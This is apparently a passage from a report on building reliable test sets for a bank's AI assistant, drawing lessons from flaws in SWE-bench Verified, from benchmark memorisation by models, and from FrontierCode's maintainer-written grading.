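SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, is better evidence of how often executable checks go wrong. Each problem comes from a bug report or request in an open-source project. A model has to change the code, and it succeeds if the project's own tests pass.

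OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that many SWE-bench tests were too specific and many problem descriptions too vague. In 2024 the company had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three checking each one separately, and kept 500.

That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

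| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests require details that a correct solution does not need | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name did not appear in the description. A correct solution that used a different name would fail.

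The audit covered problems that were difficult for a model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it represents about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If no model could solve those without having seen the answers, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

Models could exceed that limit by remembering the answers, so the benchmark partly measured memory instead of programming skill. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

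OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which also needed repairs. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes changes that hide a project's history and block access to GitHub, where a model could look up the solution.

Three expert reviews per problem were not enough in 2024, probably because it is hard to predict every correct solution by reading a test. Later models wrote correct solutions that the tests rejected, which gave reviewers specific cases to examine. The bank should recheck any question that several versions of its assistant fail. As with the human labels, it should check a random sample of the remaining questions, since some of those may reveal the answer.

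### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain a project. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, therefore measures whether a maintainer would merge the code into their project.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark whose first version has 150 tasks, which maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to write. They spent more than 40 hours on each task. Software checks whether a submitted code change works and breaks nothing else, and a model judges qualities such as readability, using criteria written by the maintainer. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

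The benchmark's developers also look for the faults that affected SWE-bench. Each task's author tries to pass the tests with a deliberately bad solution, which exposes tests that are too lenient, and writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, which exposes tests that are too strict. The author then writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores differ accordingly. A Cognition researcher reviews every task. For some tasks, a model adapts the tests to the names used in a solution, so that a correct change does not fail because of a name like "get_annotation".

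One task required a new function for printing warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a longer warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was identical, so the solution would have passed an ordinary output test. But the maintainer had made it an essential criterion that every line use the function, because the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed it.

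Cognition reports an 81% improvement in error rates over SWE-bench Pro, but in its announcement it applies the figure to wrongly accepted solutions in one place and to all scoring errors in another. The company also sells a coding agent, so an independent audit would be useful.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) set a higher standard for correctness, design and thoroughness than version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 47.5% to 26.3%. Among the six models compared, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from about 8 points to 22. The higher standard may explain only part of these changes, because the tasks also became larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average.

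FrontierCode still relies on human judgement. Its maintainers supply it once, when they write each task, and software then applies it to every model. The effort is worthwhile for 150 tasks that many companies will use, but at 40 hours each, the bank's 10,000 questions would take one person about 200 years of full-time work.

### Which parts need a person

The bank can save most of its reviewers' time for decisions that no program can check against the documents, mainly what to test. In a survey of people who work on ordinary software, *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (Hasan, Islam and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of 26 considered deciding what to test harder than writing the tests. A generator that works only from the bank's documents has no information about which situations staff face most often or which mistakes would do the most harm.

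Checking a sample is enough to decide whether the rest of the questions are usable. At three minutes each, checking 200 random questions against the documents would take 10 hours, compared with 500 hours for the full set. If 6 of the 200 were faulty, the fault rate for the full set would probably be between 1.4% and 6.4%. The bank could accept that rate when measuring an overall pass rate, but not when trying to detect a 2-point difference between two versions of the assistant. In that case, it should find out what the 6 faulty questions have in common, correct the generator and check a new sample.

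| Part of test-making | Human review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics and the standard for a good answer | Every time they change | The documents do not show what matters most to staff and customers |
| Questions where a mistake would be serious, such as those on dead customers' accounts | Every question | A low average fault rate does not protect against one dangerous error |
| Questions a program rewrote to make the assistant fail | Every question the bank counts as a failure | The search favours faulty questions |
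| Questions that several versions fail | Every question, if there are few enough | SWE-bench Verified shows that the test may be wrong |
| Expected answers to routine questions | Random sample | Judges miss some faults, as in Dr-CiK |
| Realism | Random sample, compared with real questions | VERA-MH shows that good scoring does not make a situation realistic |
| Judges that filter the questions | Sample of accepted and rejected questions, repeated when the judge or generator changes | A judge can let faults through or remove difficult questions |
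| Code that scores the answers | Once, then after every change, using deliberately good and bad answers | A fixed rule repeats its author's mistakes |
| File formats, exact duplicates and missing source passages | None, once someone has tested the code | A program can check these completely |
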